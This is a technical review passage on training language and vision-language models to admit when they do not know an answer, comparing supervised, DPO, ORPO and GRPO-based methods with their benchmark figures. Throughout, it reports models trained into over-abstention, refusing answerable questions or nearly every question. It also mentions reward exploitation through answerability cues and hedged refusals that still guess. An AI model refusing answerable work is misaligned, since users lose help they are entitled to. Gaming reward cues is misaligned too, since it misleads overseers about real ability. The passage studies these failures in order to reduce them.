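The simplest version needs only one answer per question. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had language models answer every question in a training set and compared the answers with the labels. It then trained each model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The trained model always gives an answer before stating whether it is sure, so the developer has to decide what to do with the unsure answers. The method also still trains the model to produce facts it didn't know, though followed by "I am unsure".

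A single answer can be right by luck. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question $q$ and measured their disagreement as

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j\mid q)\,\ln p(a_j\mid q)$$

where $p(a_j\mid q)$ is the share of the ten answers that give $a_j$. Ten identical answers have a score of 0, while seven of "Toyota" and three of "Honda" have a score of 0.61. The half of the questions with the most disagreement then got "I am unsure". This sorting doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it misses confident mistakes. If the model answers "Toyota" ten times and the car is a Ford, the score is 0 and the question counts as certain.

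The models were scored by average precision, which is high when correct answers come with more confidence than wrong ones. On held-out exam questions from familiar subjects, the single-answer version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68.87, compared with 51.93 after ordinary instruction tuning. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. On factual questions from unfamiliar domains, the single-answer version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.61, compared with 78.08 after ordinary tuning.

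Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, developed the version that researchers later adapted for images. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat to each question in the TriviaQA dataset and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. For known questions, they used one of the model's own correct answers as the training response. For all others, they used a stock sentence saying that the question is beyond the model's knowledge. Unlike R-Tuning, this procedure never trains the model to state a fact that it didn't already produce.

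They also turned these labels into preference pairs for DPO. They trained the model on half of the questions and had it answer the other half. For a known question, they ranked the correct answer above the stock sentence, and for an unknown question, they ranked the stock sentence above a wrong answer. They kept a supervised loss alongside the DPO loss because, with DPO alone, the model sometimes failed to reproduce the stock sentence.

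After Cheng and colleagues trained a model to abstain from questions it could not answer, it either answered correctly or rightly abstained in up to 78.96% of test cases. They found that supervised training alone made the model too cautious, and that preference training reduced this excess caution.

### What the threshold decides

The accuracy required for a question to count as known reflects how heavily mistakes are weighed against correct answers. If the threshold is the point at which answering becomes better than abstaining, 0.7 implies that a mistake is about 2.3 times as bad as a correct answer is good, and 0.9 implies nine times. Requiring all ten answers to be right is stricter still.

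Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is also noisy. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing, so about 40% of such questions become examples of abstention. A lower threshold can also cause the opposite error. At 0.7, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of counting as known. No model could learn these labels perfectly, because near the threshold they depend partly on which ten answers happened to be sampled.

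Cheng and colleagues report that a higher threshold generally increases the combined number of correct answers and justified abstentions. Part of this increase may follow from how "unknown" is defined, because a higher threshold counts more questions as unknown. An abstention is then more likely to count as justified if the test uses the same threshold.

A fixed threshold also suits only one kind of user. Someone identifying cars for a quiz can tolerate more guesses than someone filling in an insurance claim. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried training on the data from all ten thresholds at once, with a confidence level in each prompt. The user can then change how readily the model answers without retraining it.

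### Adding images

Wang and colleagues adapted the recipe to LLaVA-1.5 in 2024 and called the result InBoL. They drew questions from VQAv2, from the school science test ScienceQA, and from OVEN, a dataset of questions about the names of things in photographs. They sampled several answers from the model to each question and used the share that were right as its confidence.

A program that checks the model's answers by looking for the exact reference answer would reject "England" when the reference is "the United Kingdom". Training might then teach the model to abstain on a question it can answer. Wang and colleagues had a language model review the answers that exact matching had rejected. On 200 sampled outputs, this raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with human judges beyond chance, from 0.749 to 0.885.

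They used two thresholds instead of one. Questions with a confidence of at least 0.8 counted as known, and those at 0.2 or below counted as unknown. They left the questions in between out of the supervised examples. Of the combinations they tried between 0.2 and 0.8, this one had the widest gap and worked best, which makes sense if labels near a single threshold are noisy.

Some questions about images are also ones that no model should answer. To make examples of these, Wang and colleagues paired some questions with the wrong photographs and had GPT-4o write others that rest on a false premise or need information missing from the picture. They gave all of these questions a confidence of 0. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, gave similar results.

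GPT-4o explained why each of its questions had no answer, but the training responses came from a list of stock sentences, such as "Sorry, I don't have the expertise to answer this question." That reason would be false for a question about a hidden badge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the lack of explanations as a limitation.

### Weighting preferences by confidence

The supervised stage used about 11,000 examples, a quarter of them abstentions. A second stage then trained the model on about 24,000 preference pairs with a version of DPO that takes confidence into account. With $h_\theta(y)$ again for the shift in a response's log probability from the reference model, the loss is

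$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[c\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_1\big) + (1-c)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_2\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_k = h_\theta\big(y_w^{(k)}\big) - h_\theta\big(y_l^{(k)}\big)$$

where $c$ is the original model's confidence on the question and $\Delta_k$ compares the better and worse responses in pair $k$. For a known question, both pairs prefer the correct answer to abstention. For an unknown one, both prefer abstention to a wrong answer. In these two cases the weights add up to 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO.

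The weights matter for the questions in between. Suppose the badge is blurred and the model correctly answers "Toyota" in seven of ten attempts and "Honda" in the other three. In the first pair, "Toyota" is preferred to "Honda" with a weight of 0.7, and in the second, abstention is preferred to "Honda" with a weight of 0.3. At the start of training, both differences are 0, so the loss is 0.693 whatever the confidence. The first updates push "Toyota" up with a weight of 0.7, abstention up with a weight of 0.3, and "Honda" down with a weight of 1. At a confidence of 0.3, the two upward weights would swap and the downward weight would stay the same.

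The loss therefore always penalizes the wrong answer, and confidence only sets the relative weight given to the other two responses. Neither pair compares "Toyota" with abstention directly, so which of the two the model ends up preferring also depends on how likely each was after the supervised stage.

### Fewer mistakes, at different prices

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require common sense or general knowledge. The trust score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Ordinary supervised training used correct answers for all answerable questions and abstentions only for the unanswerable ones.

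| Training | Correct answers | Refusal rate | Accuracy when answering | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.56% | 0.00% | 78.6% | 57.13 |
| None, but a prompt to abstain if unsure | 56.77% | 26.20% | 76.9% | 39.74 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 74.32% | 3.49% | 77.0% | 52.14 |
| Supervised training with the model's own boundary | 55.50% | 36.24% | 87.0% | 47.24 |
| The same, then weighted DPO | 72.23% | 17.64% | 87.7% | 62.10 |

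With prompting, the model abstained from a quarter of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest fell slightly, so its abstentions seem to have had little to do with which questions it would have got wrong.

Supervised training on the model's own boundary made it more reliable when it answered, but it removed 23 percentage points of correct answers along with 13 points of wrong ones, which lowered the trust score. If the model's other answers stayed the same, the original model would have got nearly two thirds of the newly refused questions right, so the trained model was over-abstaining on a large scale. Weighted DPO removed 6 points of correct answers and 11 points of wrong ones. The resulting model was about as accurate when it answered as the one from the supervised stage, but it answered many more questions.

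On the specialist questions in MMMU, the order was reversed. Weighted DPO had a trust score of −4.00, below both the supervised model's 0.11 and the 0 that a model gets by always abstaining. The original model scored −30.60. If it abstained at random, it would score about −9.3 at the supervised model's refusal rate of 69.67%, and about −13.3 at weighted DPO's rate of 56.67%. Both trained models beat random abstention by a little over nine points, so they were apparently about equally good at choosing when to abstain, and the supervised model scored higher because it abstained more.

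The gains were larger on a test from the same sources as the training data. Ordinary supervised training and weighted DPO both raised the share of correct answers from the original model's 46.1% to 49.1%. Their trust scores were 8.9 and 28.5 respectively, which imply refusal rates of 10.7% and 30.3%. Weighted DPO therefore gave about half as many wrong answers as supervised training. However, the test was well suited to abstention, because Wang and colleagues chose questions so that the original model would get about half of them wrong.

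Both trained models abstained more often on questions where the original model had been less confident, including on A-OKVQA, which was not in the training data. On unanswerable questions from VizWiz, the refusal rate rose from 9.00% to 76.01% after the supervised stage, then fell to 69.97% after the preference stage, weighted DPO. That stage therefore removed some justified abstentions along with the needless ones.

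The confidence weights contributed less than the preference pairs. Across four tests from other sources, plain DPO had an average trust score of 26.11, and the weighted version trained on the same pairs scored 31.71. But plain DPO reached 30.06 when the pairs for every question in the middle group favoured abstention over a wrong answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the weighted version scored only 1.3 points higher than plain DPO on the same pairs.

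### Questions about obscure things

In VQAv2, a model may answer wrongly because it misperceives the image or because it lacks knowledge, and InBoL treats both cases alike. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to isolate missing knowledge. They started with InfoSeek, whose questions often concern obscure places, buildings or species. They used a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, to remove unclear images, imprecise answers, and questions that required only reading or simple perception. In the garage example, this filter would keep a question about a company's history if the badge is legible but drop a question about a blurred badge.

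The Visual-Idk dataset counts a question as known if LLaVA-1.5 answers it correctly in at least seven of ten samples. It has 20,000 training examples and 3,000 test questions, with about 60% known and 40% unknown. The preference pairs follow the method of Cheng and colleagues, except that for unknown questions the rejected response is the model's most confident wrong answer.

Song and colleagues compared supervised training with three kinds of preference training that continued from it. One was DPO, and the other two, CPO and ORPO, need no reference model. ORPO adds to the supervised loss the term

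$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{1-\pi_\theta(y)}$$

ORPO's extra term compares the current probabilities of the two responses, regardless of how much they have changed. In the earlier DPO example, where the probability of abstaining rises from 0.02 to 0.06 and that of guessing "Toyota" falls from 0.20 to 0.10, this term falls from 2.58 to 1.01, still well above the 0.693 it would be if the two responses were equally likely. It therefore continues to train the model strongly towards abstaining until abstaining is more likely than guessing "Toyota".

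The main measure, the Truthful rate, is the share of questions the model answers correctly plus the share that are unknown and that it declines to answer. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the first three columns of numbers, the model got only the image and the question. In the last three, it also got two worked examples and an instruction to admit when it doesn't know.

| Training | Correct | Justified abstentions | Truthful rate | Correct, with examples | Justified abstentions, with examples | Truthful rate, with examples |
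|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% | 45.5% | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| Supervised | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% | 27.6% | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 63.1% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 58.3% | 42.8% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 26.5% | 66.5% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 57.9% to 67.3%, comparing the untrained model with CPO when both have the examples. Song and colleagues say ORPO did best without the examples, at 60.0%, but supervised training scored 67.1%. They also write that the examples improved the Truthful rate for every method, but the examples lowered it for supervised training, both in this model and in the 13-billion-parameter one.

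The share of correct answers is a better reason to prefer ORPO. Supervised training cut it from 45.8% to 34.4%, while it was 45.9% with ORPO. The Truthful rate hides much of that loss because abstaining on an unknown question earns as much credit as answering a known one. A model that always abstained would have a Truthful rate of 40%.

The measure also treats a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad. The 32.9% of questions that count against the supervised model could be either. Its trust score would be 34.4 if they were all needless abstentions and 1.5 if they were all wrong answers. For ORPO, the scores would be 45.9 and 5.9. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell which model a user should prefer when wrong answers are worse than abstentions.

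### Why supervised training overshoots

Preference pairs show the model that the stock admission that it does not know is a bad reply to a question whose answer it knows. Supervised training doesn't show this, because it only gives the model responses to imitate.

Repeating the stock sentence probably makes the problem worse. If a model can't distinguish known from unknown questions, and 40% of its training examples end in the same sentence, it can lower its loss by giving that sentence a probability of 0.4 on every question and spreading the remaining 0.6 over the possible answers. In the tests, the model picked the most likely token at each step, so it could produce the stock sentence whenever no other first token was more likely. It could then abstain on every question for which it has no clear favourite answer, rather than on 40% of them.

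This explanation fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that trust scores were best when known questions made up three quarters of the supervised training data. It also fits the most extreme result in Visual-Idk. With worked examples in the prompt, the supervised 13-billion-parameter model abstained on almost every unknown question, but it answered only 27.5% of all questions correctly, although 60% were known.

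DPO can overcorrect and make a model abstain too rarely. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised correct answers from 34.4% after supervised training to 51.9%, but justified abstentions fell from 32.7% to 5.5%. The stock sentence is the worse response in about 60% of the pairs and the better one in 40%, so a model that can't separate the two groups well may learn to use the sentence less overall. Preference training therefore reduces over-abstention partly by making the model more likely to answer any question.

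### How far the habit transfers

Song and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models on ScienceQA without further training. They again sampled answers to find which questions the original model knew, and used equal numbers of known and unknown questions. With worked examples in the prompt, the Truthful rate was 56.1% before training, 59.5% after supervised training and 63.8% after ORPO. ORPO raised justified abstentions by 9.9 points and lowered correct answers by 2.2 points. This is reasonable evidence of transfer because the test includes questions that the model should answer. The untrained model already abstained from about half of the unknown questions when prompted, so training refined behaviour that the prompt had mostly produced.

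The other two transfer tests are much weaker. One uses unanswerable questions from VizWiz, many of them about blurred or obscured photographs. Supervised training raised the refusal rate from 84.3% to 95.6%, while DPO left it at 82.8%, slightly below the untrained model. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 9.00% of such questions without an instruction to abstain. The high starting rate here suggests that the prompt caused most of the refusals.

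The second test, PMC-VQA, asks about medical images. CPO had the highest refusal rate, 93.9%. Song and colleagues count every abstention as truthful because the base model typically lacks medical expertise. But the questions do have answers, and the model must know at least a few of them, so this scoring counts some correct answers, such as identifying a fracture in an X-ray, as failures. The result shows that the model abstains in an unfamiliar field, but not that it does so because it has reached its knowledge boundary.

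### Do the probabilities show self-knowledge?

To check that the model had learned more than a stock phrase, Song and colleagues measured how likely it was to answer "I don't know." to known and unknown questions. The table shows the average log probability per token of this reply before and after ORPO. Values closer to zero mean the reply is more likely.

| Questions | Before training | After training | Change |
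|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −0.88 | −0.76 | +0.12 |
| Unknown | −0.80 | −0.63 | +0.17 |

They take the gap between −0.76 and −0.63 as proof that the model has internalised its knowledge boundary. However, the gap was already 0.08 before training and grew only to 0.13. Training mostly made the sentence more probable in general, including for questions that the model could answer. They also report perplexity, but it adds no independent evidence because it is the exponential of the negative log probability.

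The difference is also small in practical terms. If the sentence has five tokens, the model was about 1.5 times as likely to produce it for a typical unknown question as for a typical known one before training, and about 1.9 times as likely after. These are averages, and without the spread of the individual values we can't tell how often the model would rank a known question above an unknown one.

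Even a large gap wouldn't prove self-knowledge, because the model could have learned only that questions about minor bridges are usually harder than questions about famous towers. A useful test would be to train one model on another model's known and unknown labels. If it did as well with those labels as with its own, it would be learning which subjects are generally difficult. The resulting assistant might still be useful, but there would be little reason to sample ten answers from every new model to produce its own labels.

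### When nearly every question gets a refusal

Zhu and colleagues used training data that was not based on an estimate of what the model knew. They applied four training methods to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to InternVL2.5 models of similar or smaller size, using 5,000 pairs of responses in which the better one refuses an unanswerable question. To keep the models from refusing too often, they added 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, the set of human corrections to model answers.

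Supervised training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 28.92% to 98.86% on 1,320 new questions of the same four types as in MoHoBench. But the average rating of its explanations for refusing fell from 6.99 to 3.10 out of 10. A rating of 1 to 3 means the refusal gave no explanation, so the model had mostly learned to refuse without explaining why.

A change in which replies count might explain part of that fall, but it can't explain much. The rating covers only refusals, and before training the model refused fewer than a third of the questions, perhaps those with the most obvious problems. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained on one collection of images and tested on another. After DPO, the model refused 99.91% of the questions, and its reasons scored 6.45, almost the same as the 6.48 before training. The training method evidently matters more here than the number of refusals.

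Every test question is unanswerable, as in MoHoBench, so a model that had learned to refuse any question about an everyday photograph could get the same score. The RLHF-V examples don't rule this out, because many of them ask for detailed descriptions, and the model could learn to answer those and refuse questions worded like the ones in MoHoBench.

Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy on MMMU fell only from 50.85% to 49.83% after supervised training, so the model doesn't refuse everything. But MMMU consists largely of multiple-choice exam questions, which are easy to tell apart from open questions about a photograph. Accuracy on MMMU can therefore stay high even if the model now refuses to say how many elephants are in a photograph.

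In the second experiment, the DPO-trained model's accuracy on MMMU fell from 50.85% to 17.03%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must often have refused to answer or replied in an unusable form. Training on the same kind of data with SimPO, another preference method, produced a refusal rate of 98.49% and left MMMU accuracy at 51.19%. The two models performed almost equally well on unanswerable questions, so testing only those would have missed the DPO model's loss of accuracy.

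## Can reinforcement learning teach a model when to abstain?

In reinforcement learning, a developer has to decide how much to reward an abstention relative to a right or wrong answer, but doesn't have to write the ideal reply. It can make models abstain far more often, and some vision-language models have learned to do so with little over-abstention, but much of the detailed evidence comes from text-only models.

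### When does answering pay?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns $r$, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is more than $r$ only if

$$p > \frac{r+c}{1+c}$$

Under right-or-wrong grading, $r$ and $c$ are both 0, so the threshold is 0 and the model has the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. The trust score sets $r$ to 0 and $c$ to 1, which gives a threshold of one half. A developer can raise the threshold by increasing the penalty for mistakes, $c$, or the reward for abstaining, $r$. For a threshold of 90%, a developer could set $c$ to 9 and $r$ to 0, or $c$ to 1 and $r$ to 0.8.

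Developers still train vision-language models with right-or-wrong rewards. *Vision-G1* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and *LoopVL* (2026) gives a positive reward only when the final answer matches the reference answer. This approach is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check against a known answer replaces a learned reward model like the one in LLaVA-RLHF.

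### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Both models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of $G$ replies, and the program compares each reply's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises moving far from the reference model.

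Suppose the badge in the garage photograph is blurred, the car is a Toyota, and the model samples four replies. The table compares right-or-wrong grading with a reward that subtracts a point for a wrong answer.

| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Toyota" | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| "Honda" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "Honda" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
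| "I can't tell" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |

Right-or-wrong grading discourages the abstention as strongly as the wrong answers. With the penalty, training makes the abstention slightly more likely.

If the group instead contains three replies of "Honda" and one abstention, right-or-wrong grading gives all four the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, the abstention has an advantage of 1.73. If all four replies are abstentions, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, whatever the value of $r$, so a model that always abstains may continue to do so. The model also learns nothing from four wrong answers, so if it never happens to abstain, it can't learn that abstaining earns a higher reward than answering wrongly.

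Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the link between the reward and the threshold. If abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0, the formula would give a threshold of 5%, so answering would be better at any higher chance of being correct. But in the group with three wrong answers, the abstention would still have an advantage of 1.73, because only its rank in that group matters. The threshold describes the best strategy under a given reward, and GRPO may lead the model to a different one.

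### Abstention rewards for vision-language models

In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained models to abstain when an image could show something either harmless or dangerous, such as a pile of unlabelled capsules. The model describes the image, judges whether that description supports a conclusion, and then replies. A small reward model evaluates each step separately.

Reddy and colleagues trained the reward model on 3,000 worked examples, half of which contain an error in the description or the judgement. In one example, the description wrongly says a baseball team's uniforms are too blurred to read, and the reply declines to name the team. The labels mark both the description and the reply as wrong, which should discourage the model from inventing a reason to abstain. For comparison, they trained another reward model on the same examples with only the final reply labelled.

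They then used each reward model to train Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E4B with GRPO on 2,500 pairs of images and requests, 35% of them ambiguous. The table adds $d'$, the measure of discrimination used for HumbleBench, calculated from the two abstention rates.

| Model | Reward | Abstains on ambiguous images | Abstains on clear, safe images | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 21.8% | 0.26% | 2.0 |
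| Qwen 3.5 2B | Final reply only | 72.5% | 11.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Every step | 91.1% | 4.84% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 12.1% | 0.17% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Final reply only | 28.5% | 1.25% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Every step | 38.8% | 1.76% | 1.8 |

Rewarding every step made Qwen much better at telling ambiguous images from clear ones. Rewarding only the final reply mainly made it more likely to abstain whether or not the image was ambiguous, and over-abstention rose to 11.7%. For Gemma, $d'$ barely changed with either reward, so the additional abstentions probably reflect a greater general tendency to abstain. The values for the untrained models are rough because those models had at most three false abstentions.

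The gain also depends heavily on how replies are scored. A separate evaluation of the same ambiguous images counted a reply as correct only if it declined because of the ambiguity. By that measure, Qwen improved from 48.66% to 61.55% with step-level rewards, a gain of 13 points instead of 69, and did not improve with the final-reply reward. The table apparently leaves out refusals made for other reasons, since its rates for abstaining and helping add up to 100%. Reddy and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge in both evaluations without checking its judgements against people's. They also did not average over repeated runs.

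Other researchers have rewarded models for rejecting false premises about videos. *Learning to Refuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for the task of finding the part of a video that matches a description. If the video shows a chef cooking pasta and the user asks for the part where the chef cuts steaks, the model should say there is no such part. An earlier model, *Tempo-R0* (2025), was also rewarded for refusing such requests, and its developers call the proportion of mismatched examples crucial.

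Lee and colleagues used 2,500 descriptions that matched their videos and 7,500 in which GPT-5-mini had changed one to three details. For a matching description, the main reward is the overlap between the predicted and correct time spans in the video. For an altered description, the main reward is 1 if the model gives no time span and 0 otherwise. Other rewards encourage the model to explain the mismatch and reconstruct the original description.

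The model Time-R1 was tested on 100 matching and 100 mismatched descriptions written by people. Its F1 scores imply that training raised correct refusals from 38 to 62, while needless refusals went from 20 to 19. For VideoChat-R1, correct refusals rose from 29 to 56 and needless ones from 17 to 21. Training therefore made both models better at telling matching descriptions from mismatched ones, but they still accepted many that were mismatched.

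The choice of examples mattered more than the extra rewards. When Lee and colleagues trained Time-R1 on mismatches made by shuffling descriptions between videos, its F1 score on descriptions with one altered detail fell from 60.0 to 55.6. When they used the deliberately altered descriptions instead, with only the main reward, the score rose to 68.0, and the extra rewards brought it to 70.6. A description of a completely different video is so easy to reject that the model doesn't learn to check details. Training hardly affected the model's ability to find the right part of a video when there was one.

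### Reducing errors without rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can also cause hallucination in the reasoning that comes before an answer. *Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies inaccurate initial descriptions as one cause, because later reasoning builds on them. In their method, the model plans and writes a caption before it reasons and answers. A language model then tries to respond from the caption alone, and the quality of its response determines a reward for the caption.

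They also found that too little variety in the sampled answers leads to overconfidence, and that training examples can interfere with one another. They therefore choose questions whose sampled answers earn widely varying rewards, which also avoids groups that give GRPO no training signal. To limit interference, they control the similarity between examples' effects on the model's parameters. They report significantly fewer hallucinations and better accuracy.

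A caption reward should help when a car's badge is visible and the model has overlooked it. When the badge is hidden, the reward could encourage guessing, because a lucky mention of "Toyota" helps a language model name the maker, while a truthful statement that a suitcase covers the badge does not. To prevent this, the reward would have to give credit for recognising that the question can't be answered from the image.

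### What text-only models show about the trade-off

*TruthRL* (2025) trains text-only models with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values as in the trust score. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with right-or-wrong grading and with its own method. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

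| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

The right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers and eliminated abstention. The TruthRL reward removed about three quarters of the remaining wrong answers, along with many correct ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of correct answers to excessive caution. But if the two models otherwise answer alike, the right-or-wrong model was correct on about 40% of the questions on which the TruthRL model abstained. That is below the threshold of one half, so abstaining on many of those questions gives a higher expected reward than answering. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions,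 the corresponding figure is 58%, which does indicate over-abstention.

Gao and colleagues found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions are common early in training. As in the car example, each such group pushes the model towards abstaining, however small the reward for it. In some runs the model soon abstained on every question and then stopped learning.

KARL tries to avoid this problem by adjusting the reward for abstaining for each group of sampled answers. If any answer in the group is right, KARL treats the question as known, and abstaining loses a point, as a wrong answer does. If none is right, abstaining gains a point. In an initial stage, part of the data uses right-or-wrong rewards so that the model practises answering before it learns to abstain more.

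This approach makes the model answer more often. KARL gives 7.8 points more correct answers than the TruthRL reward on Natural Questions, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. If a mistake does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the TruthRL model is the better choice.

KARL's definition of a known question is also generous. In a group of eight attempts, a question that the model answers correctly only 20% of the time has an 83% chance of counting as known. *REIN* (2026), which uses a similar rule, acknowledges that the estimated boundary depends on the group size and sampling settings as well as the model. By contrast, the confidence-weighted DPO in InBoL uses the share of correct answers, so a single lucky guess matters less.

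Changing the reward for abstaining also affects how strongly correct answers are encouraged, because GRPO measures every reply's reward against the same mean. In the first car example, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 would lower the correct answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.26. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this side effect by adjusting only the advantage of abstentions, after the normalisation. On 17 of 31 datasets, its text-only model had a better abstention F1 than one trained with the TruthRL reward, and average accuracy was almost unchanged. This was a single run, and such a small lead could be due to chance.

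### Do models follow the threshold?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at one point. They trained two small text-only models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice medical questions. The thresholds in the table come from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstains | Granite's accuracy when answering | Qwen abstains | Qwen's accuracy when answering |
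|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 50% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 71% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | – | 41% | 82% |

Both models abstained more as the threshold rose. With four options, a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so it makes sense that neither model abstained at the lowest setting. But Granite went from 7% to 78% abstention with a fairly small change in reward, and at 0.3 it stopped answering altogether. A setting that works for one model can therefore make another useless. Granite's accuracy at the previous setting suggests that answering about a fifth of the questions would still have earned it more reward than abstaining.

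Training also didn't clearly improve on prompting. When Qwen had an "I don't know" option but no further training, its trust score was 38.1. After training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, which matches the trust score exactly, it scored 28.7, and with a reward of 0.3 it scored 37.7. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these differences are uncertain. They do support the argument in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) for comparing training with methods that need less compute, such as prompting, using the same scoring rule.

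On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained in only 0.03% of replies before training, even when it was allowed to. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would include an abstention, and GRPO can't reinforce a reply that the model doesn't produce. After reinforcement learning alone, Granite never abstained, though its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues raised the abstention rate to around 40% by first fine-tuning the model on examples that included "I don't know", but accuracy fell to 35% or less.

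### Rewarding the right reason

Some questions leave out information needed to answer them, such as the definition of $y$ in a mathematics problem that requires finding $x^2+y$. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a text-only model with three billion parameters to identify what is missing. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judges its explanation of what is missing correct. On an answerable question, it earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining. About 30% of the training questions are unanswerable.

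For answerable questions, the formula gives a threshold of −1, so the model should always try a question that it recognises as answerable, even if it doesn't know the answer. The reward teaches it to notice missing information but not to admit that it doesn't know an answer. If the model gets half of the answerable questions right, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when a question is more than 83% likely to be unanswerable. If it can also correctly explain what is missing, this figure falls to 60%, so it should abstain more often. Liang and colleagues report that the model handles unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and still performs strongly on answerable ones.

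### When the missing information is in the image

Repeated answers give some indication of whether a text-only model knows a fact, but they are a poor guide to whether a photograph contains the answer. Suppose a question asks for the make of a car whose badge is completely hidden, and the reference answer is "Toyota" because the person who labelled the photograph knew the car. If the model says "Toyota" 30% of the time because the make is common, a group of eight sampled answers has a 94% chance of including the right one. KARL's reward would then treat the question as known and penalise abstaining, which is the only reply the photograph supports. The TruthRL reward would also give full credit to every lucky guess.

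Repeated sampling can also miss perception errors. All the replies in a group start from the same image vectors, so if the encoder represents a Ford badge as something like a Toyota badge, all eight answers may be "Toyota". If none of them abstains, GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Vision-G1's training also leaves the vision encoder fixed, so the reward can change how the language model responds to a blurred detail but can't make the encoder preserve it.

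Using labels for whether the image supports an answer would avoid rewarding lucky guesses, and HumblePRM depends on such labels. But a model could also earn the reward by exploiting cues to answerability, such as blanked-out table cells, which *From Knowing to Abstaining* found in existing datasets.

The reward must also distinguish genuine abstentions from replies that use the language of refusal but still attempt an answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, found some of these mixed replies in vision-language models after supervised and preference training. A program that looks only for "I can't tell" would reward "I can't tell, but it's a Toyota" as an abstention.

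Even an outright refusal may have little to do with the image. In InternVL3-2B, one of the models Suresh and colleagues tested, an instruction to refuse when the image lacks evidence raised refusals by 27 points. A general instruction to refuse questions that should not be answered, with no mention of evidence, raised them by 41 points. Rewarding the explanation as well, as in Abstain-R1, could help separate refusals based on the image from those that aren't, but the judge would need to check the image to verify an explanation such as "a suitcase hides the badge."

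## What does this training do to instruction following?

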